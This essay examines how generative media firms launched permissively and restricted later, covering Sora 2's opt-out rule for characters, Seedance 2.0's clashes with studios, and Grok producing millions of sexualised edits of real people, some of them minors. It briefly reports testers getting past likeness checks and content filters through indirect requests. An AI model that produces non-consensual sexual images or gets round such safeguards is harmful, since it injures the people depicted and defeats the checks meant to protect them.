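# Ship first, restrict later: why generative media firms launch permissively, and what later restrictions can undo

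## What launching first and restricting later means

Generative media systems are AI models that produce images, video, speech or music from a line of text, a photograph or a recording. Many companies have opened such systems to the public since 2022. OpenAI's Sora 2 makes video, Stability AI's Stable Diffusion makes images, ElevenLabs imitates voices, and Suno and Udio make songs. These systems can also show a real person in a scene that never happened or copy a studio's cartoon character. Each company has to decide how much of this to allow. Some allow nearly all of it at first and tighten the rules when people object.

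A permissive launch here means a public release that lacks limits the company could have applied and that foreseeable misuse justified. A retroactive restriction is a limit the company adds after the public has used the product without it.

Companies often change their rules after a launch for innocent reasons, so the order of events proves little by itself. Three conditions together distinguish this pattern from an honest mistake or a technical limit: people inside or outside the company had described the misuse before the release, the company or a competitor already had a working restriction, and the company applied one only after complaints.

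What counts as foreseeable changes with time. When Microsoft put its chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016, trolls fed it offensive phrases until it produced offensive posts of its own, and Microsoft removed it and apologised. Three years later, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, cited Tay as the standard example and wrote that designers of future products would have to plan for malicious users. A company launching after that could still be surprised by a particular trick, but hardly by people trying to misuse its product. It is usually easier to check whether a safeguard was available at launch. Shortly before the public release of Stable Diffusion, ETCentric reported in *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) that the generator lacked the filters OpenAI's DALL-E 2 already used to block pictures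 of public figures.

Sora 2 meets all three conditions, and the dispute over it was about whether the default should be opt-out or opt-in. An opt-out rule lets a company use a character or a face until the owner objects, while an opt-in rule requires the owner's agreement first. OpenAI launched Sora 2 with opt-out for copyrighted characters and opt-in for a real person's likeness, meaning their recognisable face, body or voice. Cartoon Brew reported that talent agencies and studios told their clients to opt out, and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman soon promised controls for characters closer to the opt-in model. Altman wrote in *Sora update #1* that the company had spent a lot of time discussing the matter before launch. OpenAI had therefore foreseen the problem, and it already had an opt-in mechanism in the same app.

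The default determines who does the work. Under opt-out, silence counts as permission, so a rightsholder (the person or company that owns the copyright or controls the likeness) must learn that the product exists, find the procedure and name what they want protected, then repeat this for the next company's product. A film studio has lawyers to do this, but an illustrator with one successful character probably doesn't.

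### The usual sequence

Cases of this kind tend to move through five steps:

1. Release. The company opens the product with few limits.
2. Rapid spread. Users make the things that a limit would have stopped, and post them where other people will see them.
3. Complaint. Studios, estates, unions, victims or governments object, in public or through lawyers.
4. Partial restriction. The company blocks the uses that drew the complaints and leaves most of the rest alone.
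5. Settlement, licence or withdrawal. The company pays for what happened, buys permission to go on, or takes the product or feature down.

Not every case reaches the last step, and the steps can overlap, since a lawsuit may arrive before any restriction does. The fourth step deserves some suspicion because the restriction tends to fit whoever complained, which favors people who have someone to speak for them. OpenAI cracked down on Sora videos of Michael Jackson, Martin Luther King Jr. and the television presenter Mister Rogers only after an outcry from family estates and an actors' union, according to Fortune (2025). In its *Urgent Demand to Remove the Sora 2 AI Video Tool*, the American consumer advocacy group Public Citizen asked OpenAI to go directly to withdrawal.

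The sequence is older than generative AI. Scientific American's *Marilyn Monroe in Game of Thrones?* compares Sora to early YouTube, which was full of infringing uploads until a lawsuit pushed the company to fingerprint every upload. YouTube still became a very large business, which may be part of why its example did not frighten later companies.

### Where a guardrail can sit

How much a company can do at the fourth step depends on where its guardrails are and who holds the model. A guardrail is any technical or account-level measure that stops a system from producing certain material. A trained model consists of weights, which are numbers set during training. In a hosted service, the weights stay on the company's computers and users send requests to them. With open weights, anyone can download the file and run it without the company's involvement.

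| Place | What the company does there | Can it still change this in a hosted service? | Can it still change this in open weights? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | Leaves out certain works, people or kinds of image | Yes, but only by training a new model and swapping it in | Only in the next version; existing copies keep what they learned |
| The model | Trains it further so that it avoids certain material | Yes, by replacing the model | Only in the next version, and users can train the change away |
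| Request filter | Checks the text, photo or recording before the model runs | Yes | No; users can switch off any filter that came with the file |
| Output filter | Checks the finished image, clip or song before the user gets it | Yes | No, for the same reason |
| Account rules | Requires sign-up, payment or proof of identity; limits use; bans people | Yes | No, because users need no account |
| Download and sharing rules | Adds watermarks, blocks downloads, sets terms for publishing | Yes for new files; not for files that users have saved | Only on paper, through the licence |

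Nearly every entry in the hosted column is a yes because a company that runs its own service can tighten almost any limit later. When it leaves a limit off, it has chosen to. A company that releases open weights makes these decisions once and can tighten almost nothing afterward. Users can also build a fine-tuned variant, a small add-on or modified copy that adapts the released model to one subject, such as a particular person's face, and the developer has no say in it.

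Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, described this trade-off as six levels of access: fully closed, staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. As a system opens up, outside researchers can examine it better, but its developer has less control over it. She wrote that companies can add guardrails long after deployment, but that these work best when they ship with the release. She also noted that someone has to decide what a filter blocks, and that a filter on socially sensitive topics can end up blocking whole groups of people. The filter that came with Stable Diffusion, for example, mainly caught sexual images and let violence and gore through, which reflected someone's judgement about what is unsafe. A company that launches with few filters can therefore claim, sometimes fairly, that it did not want to block legitimate work. That claim is much weaker when the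 missing limit is narrow, such as a check that people have agreed to have their voices copied.

### History: staged and withheld releases

Several companies released their generators in other ways. The first well-known example was GPT-2, a text model that wrote coherent paragraphs. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but published only the smallest of its four sizes, with 124 million parameters (another word for weights), because it feared that people would use the larger ones for fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. OpenAI published a 355-million-parameter version in May, a 774-million version in August and the full 1.5-billion version in November.

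OpenAI used the time between GPT-2 releases to examine the model's risks. Four research groups studied how easily readers and software could detect its text, what biases the text carried, and how extremists might use it, while OpenAI watched online forums for signs of misuse. Solaiman and colleagues found some discussion of misuse, mostly among people who lacked the skill to carry it out, and minimal evidence of actual misuse. Meanwhile, students at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. OpenAI eventually made GPT-2's weights available to everyone.

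People still disagree about what the staged release of GPT-2 proved. In early 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* described the company's caution over GPT-2 as disproportionate to the model's apparent power. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who had been closely involved in the release, objected publicly, according to Nolan (2025), *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*. He said the staged release already followed the learn-as-you-go method that OpenAI now recommends, and that security experts thanked the company for it. The low level of misuse is consistent with both accounts. The model may have been too weak to be worth abusing, or the delay may have helped, and nobody ran a comparison that could distinguish the two.

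Google took a similar approach with music. In January, its researchers described a text-to-music model in *MusicLM* (2023). To test how far it reproduced its training data, they gave it up to ten seconds of a training piece and compared the next five seconds of its output, in an intermediate coded form, with the original. Fewer than 0.2% of the continuations matched exactly, and about 1% of the examples matched approximately. Even so, they cited the risk of misappropriating creative work and wrote that they had "no plans to release models at this point". Less than four months later, on 10 May, Google opened sign-ups for a hosted version, as Yim and Manickavasagam (2023) announced in *Turn ideas into music with MusicLM*. Google had already restricted that version so that users could not generate vocals or imitate specific artists, according to Engadget's *Google opens up access to its text-to-music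 AI* (2023).

Companies held back synthetic speech for longer. Meta's Voicebox could copy the style of a voice from a two-second sample, and Meta said in *Introducing Voicebox* (2023) that it would not publish the model or the code because of the potential for misuse. It published a paper, some samples and a description of a classifier for telling Voicebox speech from real speech. Within months Meta replaced Voicebox with a successor, which went to hand-picked researchers, according to Meta's *Audiobox* (2023). The successor's public demo marked its audio with an inaudible watermark and made anyone adding a voice read out a prompt that kept changing, so that a recording of somebody else would be hard to use. Meta had taken the demo down by February 2026.

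OpenAI's Voice Engine could clone a voice from fifteen seconds of speech. *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (OpenAI, 2024) describes a preview for a small group of partners, who had to obtain the speaker's explicit consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial. OpenAI also wrote that any broad release should include a check that the original speaker is knowingly adding their voice and a list of prominent voices that the system refuses to imitate. More than two years later, OpenAI still limited cloning from a recording to eligible customers and required a separate recording of the same speaker reading a consent phrase. This is about as close as the industry has come to deciding on restrictions first and then launching with them.

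Stable Diffusion took the opposite approach. Stability AI began in August 2022 with something like a staged release, giving the code to just over a thousand researchers, but Solaiman records that the weights leaked twelve days after the first hosted access. The company then published them for everyone. In *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, it explained that the licence made users responsible for ethical and legal use, and that the safety filter was on by default but users could "readily" adjust it. The weights have circulated ever since, along with many fine-tuned variants.

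### The argument over early release

OpenAI calls releasing early and adjusting "iterative deployment". It argues that AI improves in steps, so studying how people use the present system is the way to make the next one safe, and that each release gives society time to adapt. After giving outsiders access to its text models for two years from 2020, OpenAI wrote that it had gained insights into misuse that it could not have had otherwise. More recently, its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that a model built for long tasks had failed in ways that tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access. It seems not to have foreseen these failures, but it found them through limited internal use, without a public launch.

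Critics object that the public bears the risk while the company learns. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, told Nolan that OpenAI's approach amounted to "reckless experimenting on the public". An opinion piece in The Hill imagined a drug company selling a medicine with known safety problems so that people could get a feel for it. The analogy is a little unfair, since drug companies do test on people, but they test in stages on consenting volunteers, which is much more like the Voice Engine preview than Sora 2. Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that OpenAI's approach works best when releases are frequent and each changes little, and that a new AI system may differ a lot from the last.

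In the media cases, whether launching first was justified depends largely on whether the company learned anything it didn't already know. Altman defended the Sora launch on the ground that with a product out "we can do more than just theorize". ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025), a blog that follows AI and copyright, called the retreat to something like opt-in predictable and interpreted the original policy as a way to get press coverage. The blog is guessing about the motive, but its point about predictability is harder to answer, because no one needed a public trial to find out that studios object to strangers using their characters. Early release is easier to justify when the failure is new and the company can still act on what it learns, which in practice means a hosted service. Even then, a fake video can harm someone who has never opened the app, whereas a drug harms the person who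 takes it.

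## Video: changing the default for characters and faces

OpenAI released Sora 2 on 30 September 2025, along with an iPhone app, also called Sora, that worked much like TikTok. Users typed a description, got a short video with sound and posted it to a feed where others could remix it. The app was invite-only at first but reached a million downloads within five days, according to the essay *Dream machine* (2026).

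OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) lists sexual material, terrorist propaganda, encouragement of self-harm, most public figures and music imitating living artists among the things the app would try to block from launch. The app checked the user's request, then each frame of the finished video and a transcript of its speech. The list does not mention film or television characters, and OpenAI offered only to honour takedown requests from creators who thought a video infringed their work.

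OpenAI could also block characters. Disney had opted out before the launch, and Gizmodo's *The First 24 Hours of Sora 2* reported that users who asked for Darth Vader or Mickey Mouse were refused. Meanwhile, eWeek's *OpenAI Is Going To Let Copyright Holders Opt Out of Sora 2* described people making videos of SpongeBob SquarePants, Pikachu and Mario, whose owners had not opted out. OpenAI was already blocking one studio's characters, so technical difficulty is a weak explanation for why it didn't block the others.

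### Who has to act

Under the launch rule, the owner of a character had to fill in a form. *OpenAI's "Sora" Sparks Copyright and Fair Use Debate* (2025), an article on a Harvard law journal's site, explains that an owner could ask OpenAI to block a specific character or could flag a specific video, but could not ask for protection of everything it owned. Flagging a video did not stop users from making another. A studio with a large catalogue therefore had to list its characters one by one and watch the feed for any it had left out. OpenAI did tell talent agencies and studios about the procedure around the time of the launch, according to Jackson (2025), in *OpenAI's Sora 2 Will Not Recreate Your Copyrighted Character*.

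OpenAI did not explain in its launch post, or in Altman's post three days later, why it refused blanket requests. One plausible reason is technical. A filter cannot act on "everything Paramount owns" until somebody turns the phrase into names and pictures, and requiring a request for each character leaves that job to the owner. A commercial reason seems at least as likely, since a few large studios could have removed the app's most popular characters with one letter each. Cartoon Brew added that major studios reportedly had direct agreements with OpenAI restricting some of their property, and that independent creators would almost certainly not get the same.

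The default for faces was the opposite, and people who did nothing were supposed to be kept out of videos. A user who wanted to appear in them recorded their own face and voice to make what OpenAI called a cameo. (It later renamed cameos "characters", a confusing name given the dispute over cartoon characters.) Sora ran a liveness check, meant to confirm that a real person was in front of the camera. The user then decided who could put the cameo in a video, could withdraw permission at any time, and could see and delete every video that used it, including other people's drafts.

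Sora's opt-in rule for faces depended on its check that users were who they claimed to be. The deepfake-detection company Reality Defender told TIME that it had beaten Sora's protection against impersonation within 24 hours, using public footage of well-known people, including chief executives and entertainers. Reality Defender sells detection products, so it has a reason to advertise the result. Still, an opt-in rule fails at its purpose if it accepts someone else's face as the user's own.

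### The reversal of 3 October

*OpenAI wasn't expecting Sora's copyright drama* (Field, 2025) reports that Sora's first few days brought videos of SpongeBob as a Nazi and Pikachu as a criminal. On Friday 3 October, Altman announced that rightsholders would get finer control over their characters, including the option to ban their use entirely. Users had already noticed that requests for *South Park* no longer worked, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI suddenly remembers that copyright law exists*.

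Under the plan, an owner might, for instance, allow a character in some kinds of scene and forbid it in others. Altman also said that OpenAI would try sharing revenue with owners who let people use their characters. He said that some "edge cases" would get through, and that the company would experiment in Sora and then apply the results to its other products.

Neither the studios nor users were satisfied. TheWrap's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Stresses Hollywood’s Uneasy Alliance With AI* reported that the Motion Picture Association (MPA), the trade body of the big Hollywood studios, responded on the Monday by calling for "immediate and decisive action". Users posted videos complaining about the new limits. Gizmodo's *You Can’t Use Copyrighted Characters in OpenAI’s Sora Anymore* attributed the complaints to many people's creativity depending on characters that somebody else had invented. That's a little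 harsh, since fan fiction has always borrowed characters, but the complaints do show that users had come to see the permission as a right in less than a week.

### The argument over opt-out

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Legal Chief Moves Nimbly When Copyright Backlash Hits* (2025) quoted the MPA's objection that preventing infringement "remains their responsibility—not rightsholders'". The studios regard a character as property, so they think a company that wants to use one should ask, and can't create a right to use it by announcing a deadline or a form. Creative industries had already made much the same complaint about opt-out schemes for training data. The objection to the default is about who does the policing, so it doesn't depend on winning the separate legal questions of whether the videos infringed and who would be liable for them.

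OpenAI's general counsel, Che Chang, told Bloomberg Law that the company had followed a "thoughtful, deliberative process" and had consulted rightsholders before and after the release. Chang denied that the opt-out launch was a publicity stunt and said nobody could be sure beforehand how popular the app would be. Altman gave a more commercial defence, writing that many rightsholders were excited about "interactive fan fiction" and expected it to make their characters more valuable, but wanted a say in how people used them.

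Consultation doesn't help the defence much, since it only confirms that OpenAI had reason to expect the objection. Studios had recently sued other makers of AI image and video generators, and OpenAI had faced similar complaints itself. In 2024 it withdrew a ChatGPT voice after Scarlett Johansson objected that it resembled hers, and in March 2025 its image generator set off a craze for pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. Copyright doesn't protect a style, so the legal objection to the Ghibli pictures was weaker, but they also drew criticism.

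A better argument for opt-out, which OpenAI seems not to have made, is that opt-in treats an owner who never answers the same as one who says no. Many old characters belong to companies that have closed, or to heirs who don't know they own anything, and under a strict opt-in rule nobody could use these characters, even for parody. Opt-in also encourages AI companies to block anything that might belong to someone.

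### What the new filter caught and missed

The filter blocked too much. After the change, Sora refused characters whose copyright had expired, including Winnie the Pooh and the Mickey Mouse of *Steamboat Willie*, according to a news report reposted on Poliverso. The reporter also asked for a video of Dracula, the title character of Bram Stoker's 1897 novel, in Paris and got a message that it might be too similar to "third-party content".

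The filter also let protected material through. 404 Media's *OpenAI Can’t Fix Sora’s Copyright Infringement Problem* describes an informal test in which the app refused direct requests for a Nintendo game, a Fox cartoon and a live streamer, but the reporter still obtained recognisable versions of the game and the cartoon and a close imitation of the streamer. A test of three subjects chosen by a journalist can't give a failure rate, but it does show that the filter blocked direct requests more reliably than it blocked videos of the protected material.

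The opt-in policy covered every owner in the world, but the software could only stop what OpenAI had taught it to recognise. 404 Media noted that checking requests for listed words is cheaper than checking the finished video, but works less well. Either method was bound to cover *South Park* but probably not an independent cartoonist's character, so for that cartoonist the new rule may have worked much like the old one.

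*Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (2026) found the same unevenness in a broader test of several widely used image generators, including ones from Google, Amazon and OpenAI, though not Sora. All of them produced recognisable protected material, on average for about half of the direct requests and 27–28% of the indirect ones. Refusals also varied by subject. The three models that refused most often turned down only 1–2% of requests for commercial logos, compared with roughly 30–70% in the other four categories. OpenAI's DALL·E 3 refused 24% of the logo requests, more than any other model. Low refusal rates for logos therefore look like a choice about what to block, since one company managed to block more of them.

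OpenAI's other guardrails on Sora also had gaps. *OpenAI’s Sora* (Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2025) reported on 17 October that NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, had asked the app for videos supporting 20 provably false claims and got a realistic one for 16 of them. Five of the claims came from Russian disinformation operations. The app did refuse requests that named Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. The test did not cover cartoon characters, but it took place after OpenAI had tightened the character rules, which suggests that the tightening mainly addressed the studios' complaints.

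*User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* (2025), a study of comments on Sora, quotes users who found the limits arbitrary. They complained that the app allowed something one day and blocked it the next, removed videos without explanation and gave them no way to appeal. Many accepted moderation in principle and wanted to know the rules, while others shared ways around each new block. A company that publishes its limits before launch can still annoy users, but it doesn't have to take away something they could already do.

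### Public figures who have died

Sora protected the faces of living people, but not those of dead celebrities or "historical figures". *Dream machine* reports that in the first days people treated this as a feature of the app. Users put Michael Jackson into music videos he never made. Robin Williams's daughter called the videos of her father "gross".

Videos of Martin Luther King Jr. caused the most trouble. Users made videos of him telling crude or racist jokes, stealing from a grocery store and running from the police. On 16 October, a little over two weeks after the launch, OpenAI and the King estate jointly announced that the app would block videos of him while OpenAI strengthened its guardrails for historical figures (Michigan Public, 2025). OpenAI said there were "strong free speech interests" in letting people depict historical figures, but that estates should have the final say over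 the use of a likeness.

The free speech argument is serious. Satirists, teachers and documentary makers have good reasons to show dead politicians, and it would be alarming if even a living politician could veto every depiction. But OpenAI's opt-out rule for the dead helps only those whose heirs object. The blocks were patchy even for well-known people. In thirty seconds of scrolling through the feed, 404 Media's reporter found many videos of dead rappers, including Tupac Shakur and DMX, and the basketball player Kobe Bryant.

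### The Disney licence and the closure

In December 2025, Disney agreed to license characters including Mickey Mouse and Cinderella for use on Sora, and to take a $1 billion stake in OpenAI. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026), the deal consisted entirely of stock warrants (rights to buy shares), with no cash licence fee. Disney was the studio that had refused at the start, and its characters were off limits on the first day. OpenAI later made a deal with Disney anyway, which is some evidence that refusing was worth more than staying silent.

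OpenAI was still relaxing its rules for faces on 23 March 2026, when its *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) announced that users could make videos from photographs of family and friends after attesting that the people in them had agreed. These videos had stricter limits than cameos, and the limits were stricter still for images of children. The change nevertheless weakened the original idea that the person in the video gives permission, because someone else could now give it for them.

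The next day, OpenAI announced it was closing the app. Its public message mentioned only the app, but the Wall Street Journal reported that the company was giving up on Sora as a whole, according to PetaPixel's *OpenAI Kills Sora and Loses Disney’s $1B Investment* (2026). Disney left the deal and did not invest the $1 billion. Sora has been unavailable since 26 April.

The reported reasons are commercial. Bloomberg Law wrote that OpenAI wanted to simplify its range of products. According to Field (2026), in *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator*, Sora had used a great deal of computing power without earning enough to justify it, and people in the industry thought it lagged behind its competitors. Use was also falling. Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* cited Appfigures estimates that new downloads fell 32% from November to December, a month in which most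 apps do well. OpenAI was turning towards programmers, analysts and other business customers at the time. DeepLearning.AI's newsletter article *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* adds that OpenAI had reportedly moved Sora's computing power to a new model for coding and business products, and that it cancelled video generation altogether after looking at the cost of training a successor. By then Sora 2 Pro stood 19th on a public ranking of video generators.

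Copyright may have contributed indirectly to Sora's closure, but the evidence doesn't show that it was the cause. Some people may have left because the app lost the characters they had come for, and the complaints in October fit that explanation. But interest in a novelty app tends to fade anyway, and the available figures can't separate the two effects. The Disney deal is also evidence against blaming copyright. By March OpenAI had permission to use some of the most valuable characters in the world, and it gave that up by closing Sora. A company driven out by copyright trouble would more likely have kept the licence and dropped the rest.

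### Seedance 2.0

Sora's first week did not make the next company more careful. ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, introduced its video generator Seedance 2.0 in the second week of February 2026. A clip of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt, which its maker said took a two-line prompt, spread almost at once. Other users mixed film stars, superheroes and video game characters, and some of the results drew millions of views, according to AFP's *ByteDance vows to boost safeguards after AI model infringement claims* (2026). Seedance 2.0 was then available only in China, as a limited test version, but the videos spread outside the country.

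Disney sent ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter on 13 February. Warner Bros. Discovery, Paramount Skydance, Netflix and Sony Pictures followed. According to coverage listed by Piracy Monitor, a site that follows film and television piracy, Warner complained about Superman, Batman and *Game of Thrones*, and Netflix threatened immediate litigation. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA objected to the use of its members' faces and voices in a statement quoted in TheWrap's *Disney Hits ByteDance With Cease-and-Desist*.

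By 16 February, ByteDance had promised to "strengthen current safeguards", but the European Commission (2026) noted in a summary for businesses that it had not explained what it would change. On 20 February the MPA sent its own letter, its first to a major AI company, according to Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026). The MPA wrote that it needed "far more than general statements", attached examples of copied characters, and gave ByteDance until 27 February to explain in writing what it had done.

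The MPA's letter went further than the complaints about Sora's default. To keep ByteDance from blaming its users, the MPA argued that the fault lay in how the company had built the product, because it had trained the model on the studios' work without permission and then released it without safeguards. The Decoder's *Hollywood's MPA calls Bytedance's Seedance 2.0 a machine built for systemic infringement* (2026) summarised the argument as infringement being a feature, not a bug. In a March letter published by Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, Blackburn and fellow US senator Peter Welch dismissed ByteDance's pledges as a "delay tactic" and told it to shut Seedance 2.0 down.

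ByteDance's next steps are harder to establish than OpenAI's. *ByteDance disables Seedance 2.0 features* (Wieduwilt), published in a small newsletter on AI and music, reports that the company switched off some of the model's features. ByteDance also reportedly suspended the model's worldwide release (Chen, 2026, *ByteDance agrees to reel in its AI models to protect Hollywood IPs*). The more lasting changes seem to have come with new models. In July, ByteDance released Seedance 2.5 and the image generator Seedream 5.0 Pro, which reportedly had stronger built-in protections for copyrighted work (PetaPixel, 2026, *ByteDance and Hollywood Reach Agreement Over AI Video IP Rights*).

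On 17 August, ByteDance and the Motion Picture Association (MPA) signed a memorandum of understanding, which is usually not tightly binding. Piracy Monitor's *Motion Picture Assn and Bytedance strike MOU for IP protection guidelines* (2026) reports that it covers Seedance and Seedream wherever ByteDance's products offer them, including TikTok and the video editor CapCut. The MPA's chairman, Charles Rivkin, spoke of "meaningful guardrails" and of working to strengthen them further. Neither side has publicly listed what the filters block or published a test of how well they work. This is odd because the MPA had rejected general statements in February, though it may have seen details in private. ByteDance gets no licence to use the characters and the studios get no payment, according to AskFuzz's *ByteDance signs AI copyright pact with Hollywood MPA*, a summary that draws on the Los Angeles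 Times.

As of early December 2026, no studio appears to have sued ByteDance over Seedance, despite Netflix's threat. Studios had sued another Chinese company, MiniMax, over its video generator in September 2025, so unwillingness to sue Chinese companies doesn't explain this. Most likely the letters got the studios enough of what they wanted.

### How far each company retreated

| | Sora 2 | Seedance 2.0 |
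| --- | --- | --- |
| First response | New character limits three days after launch | A promise within about a week, without details |
| What the company restricted | Copyrighted characters, then dead public figures whose estates objected | Some features and, reportedly, the worldwide release; stronger filters in later models |
| Terms with the studios | Licence from Disney in the third month, ended by the closure | Memorandum with the MPA after six months, with no licence |
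| Announced change to training data | None | None |

OpenAI moved faster, probably because it only had to extend filters that already worked on Disney's characters, whereas ByteDance seems to have done much of its work in the next generation of models. But ByteDance could limit the damage by keeping its product in China for a while, which OpenAI could not do because it had already launched to the American public.

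The bottom row of the table matters most for what a retroactive restriction can achieve, because a filter blocks a model's output without removing what the model learned. Gizmodo pointed out on Sora's first day that blocking Disney's Darth Vader in finished videos did not mean OpenAI had trained the model without him. 404 Media argued that OpenAI could solve the problem only by removing the material and training again, which would be very expensive and might produce a much worse model. That argument may be too pessimistic about filters, which can become good enough for most purposes. But it is right that every filter has to keep working against users who try to get around it, whereas a model never trained on a character needs much less filtering.

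Wieduwilt noted that ByteDance did not confirm that it had removed the disputed material from its training data. Training a new model later gave it an opportunity to do so, but the public statements about Seedance 2.5 and the memorandum mention only guardrails. Training was central to the MPA's February letter, but by August the MPA had apparently settled for control over outputs. Others are still suing over training. MediaPost's *ByteDance Must Face Suit Over Scraping* (2026) reports that in October ByteDance lost an attempt to escape a lawsuit over YouTube videos it allegedly copied to train an earlier generator, MagicVideo.

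## Edited photographs of real people: filters, paywalls and country blocks

The complaints about Sora and Seedance came mainly from studios, unions and the families of famous people. Grok's edited photographs mostly showed ordinary users of a social network, who had no trade body to complain on their behalf. Grok is a chatbot from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which at the time also owned the social network X. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, now owns xAI, which has become SpaceX Super Intelligence. Grok has its own website and app, as well as a public account on X. A user could reply to a stranger's photograph, mention that account and ask for a change, and the edited picture then appeared publicly in the thread.

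### From "spicy mode" to the flood on X

In August 2025 xAI introduced a "spicy mode" that could make adult images, including full nudity, on Grok's website. The company used it as a marketing point, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026). An adult mode need not lead to nudification, the use of AI to make a clothed, real person appear naked or sexualised without consent. A company can let users invent adult characters and still block requests to undress people in uploaded photographs.

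Virginia's attorney general, who sued Musk's companies in November 2026, argues that most major developers had already designed their products so that users couldn't make sexualised images, according to OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026). Virginia also cites Grok's published system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with each conversation. In it, xAI told the model to "assume good intent" and said that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean someone was underage. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, adds that Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025.

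Users asked Grok's account to undress people more and more often throughout December, according to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026). On 29 December, X nevertheless made this misuse easier by offering its users a feature for altering photographs of real people. Two days later Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and the number of requests rose sharply. Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, about fourteen times the 311,762 it posted in the nine days before, according to Conger, Freedman and Thompson's *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) in the New York Times.

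Musk wrote on 3 January that anyone making illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone uploading it. On 6 January, X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images. X applied its first restriction two or three days later.

### Counting the images

AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, published the first large count on 5 January. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) draws on two separate collections from 25 December to 1 January, one of 50,000 posts mentioning Grok's account and one of 20,000 images that the account had generated. At least a quarter of the posts asked for an image, and about 95% were replies, nearly always under somebody else's post. The best-known figure is that 53% of the images showed people in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini. About 81% of these people appeared to be women.

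Bouchaud used a Google model to sort the images and checked 100 of them by hand, which confirmed the proportions. The model classified 2% of all the images as showing someone aged 18 or younger. Among those, Bouchaud found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal attire, some of them very young. Only 6% of all the images showed public figures. The collection was not exhaustive, and a picture of someone in a bikini doesn't show whether the person had agreed to it. But most of that week came before Musk's post, so the surge seems to have multiplied a kind of image that already made up about half of Grok's output on X.

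The most quoted estimate, about three million sexualised images in eleven days, comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that studies online hate and disinformation. CCDH randomly sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January. Using AI, it classified 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. It then applied that share to the total to get 3,002,712. That figure is more exact than a sample can support, but with a random sample this large, chance would change the estimate by only about one percent.

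The definition matters much more. CCDH counted a picture as sexualised if it showed a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. It did not examine the prompts or original photographs. The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* reports CCDH's caution that it therefore couldn't tell which images were edits, whether the originals were already sexualised, or whether the people in them had consented. The estimate counts images, so it can't support the claim by Oregon's and Virginia's attorneys general, reported in The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026), that Grok's material victimised millions of people. Some people appeared in many images, and some images may have shown nobody real.

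CCDH's figure for children needs the same care. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and scaled them up to about 23,000. Because the count is so small, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but 23,000 is the middle of the range, and CCDH's definition includes swimwear images, which a court might treat differently. Even 19,000 sexualised images of children in eleven days on a mainstream social network is horrifying.

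Conger and colleagues used their own data to estimate a narrower figure, the share of Grok's posts that contained sexualised images of women. They ran two AI models over 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January, one to find women and the other to find sexual content, and reviewed a selection by hand. Their conservative estimate was 41%, or 1.8 million posts. This roughly agrees with CCDH's count of almost two million for women over a slightly longer period. The agreement is useful because a reader might suspect CCDH of bias, since Musk sued the group in 2023 over earlier research on X. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January.

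For comparison, Conger and colleagues cite Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos of real people, which hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. The comparison is imperfect because a video takes more work to make than a still image. But people had to seek out that forum, while Grok's pictures appeared under the victims' own posts.

### What each restriction left open

X's first restriction was a paywall. On 8 or 9 January (sources differ), it limited Grok's image tools on the platform to paying subscribers. The paywall checked only whether the user had a subscription, so a subscriber could request the same edit that a free user had made the day before.

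The paywall removed most of the people making requests, and the number of images fell a lot. It also tied each request to a payment, which makes abusers easier to trace. AI Forensics found that verified accounts had made 22% of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. Virginia argues in its lawsuit that the paywall "simply made that generation profitable". This is unfair because the volume fell, but it is right that X was now selling the function.

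The second restriction was a filter. On 14 January, X announced that it had taken technical measures to stop Grok's account from editing photographs of real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's site, reports that this applied to paying and non-paying users in every country. Such a filter has to determine whether each photograph shows a real person and whether the requested clothing is revealing, and it can get either wrong. Somebody also has to decide what counts as revealing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

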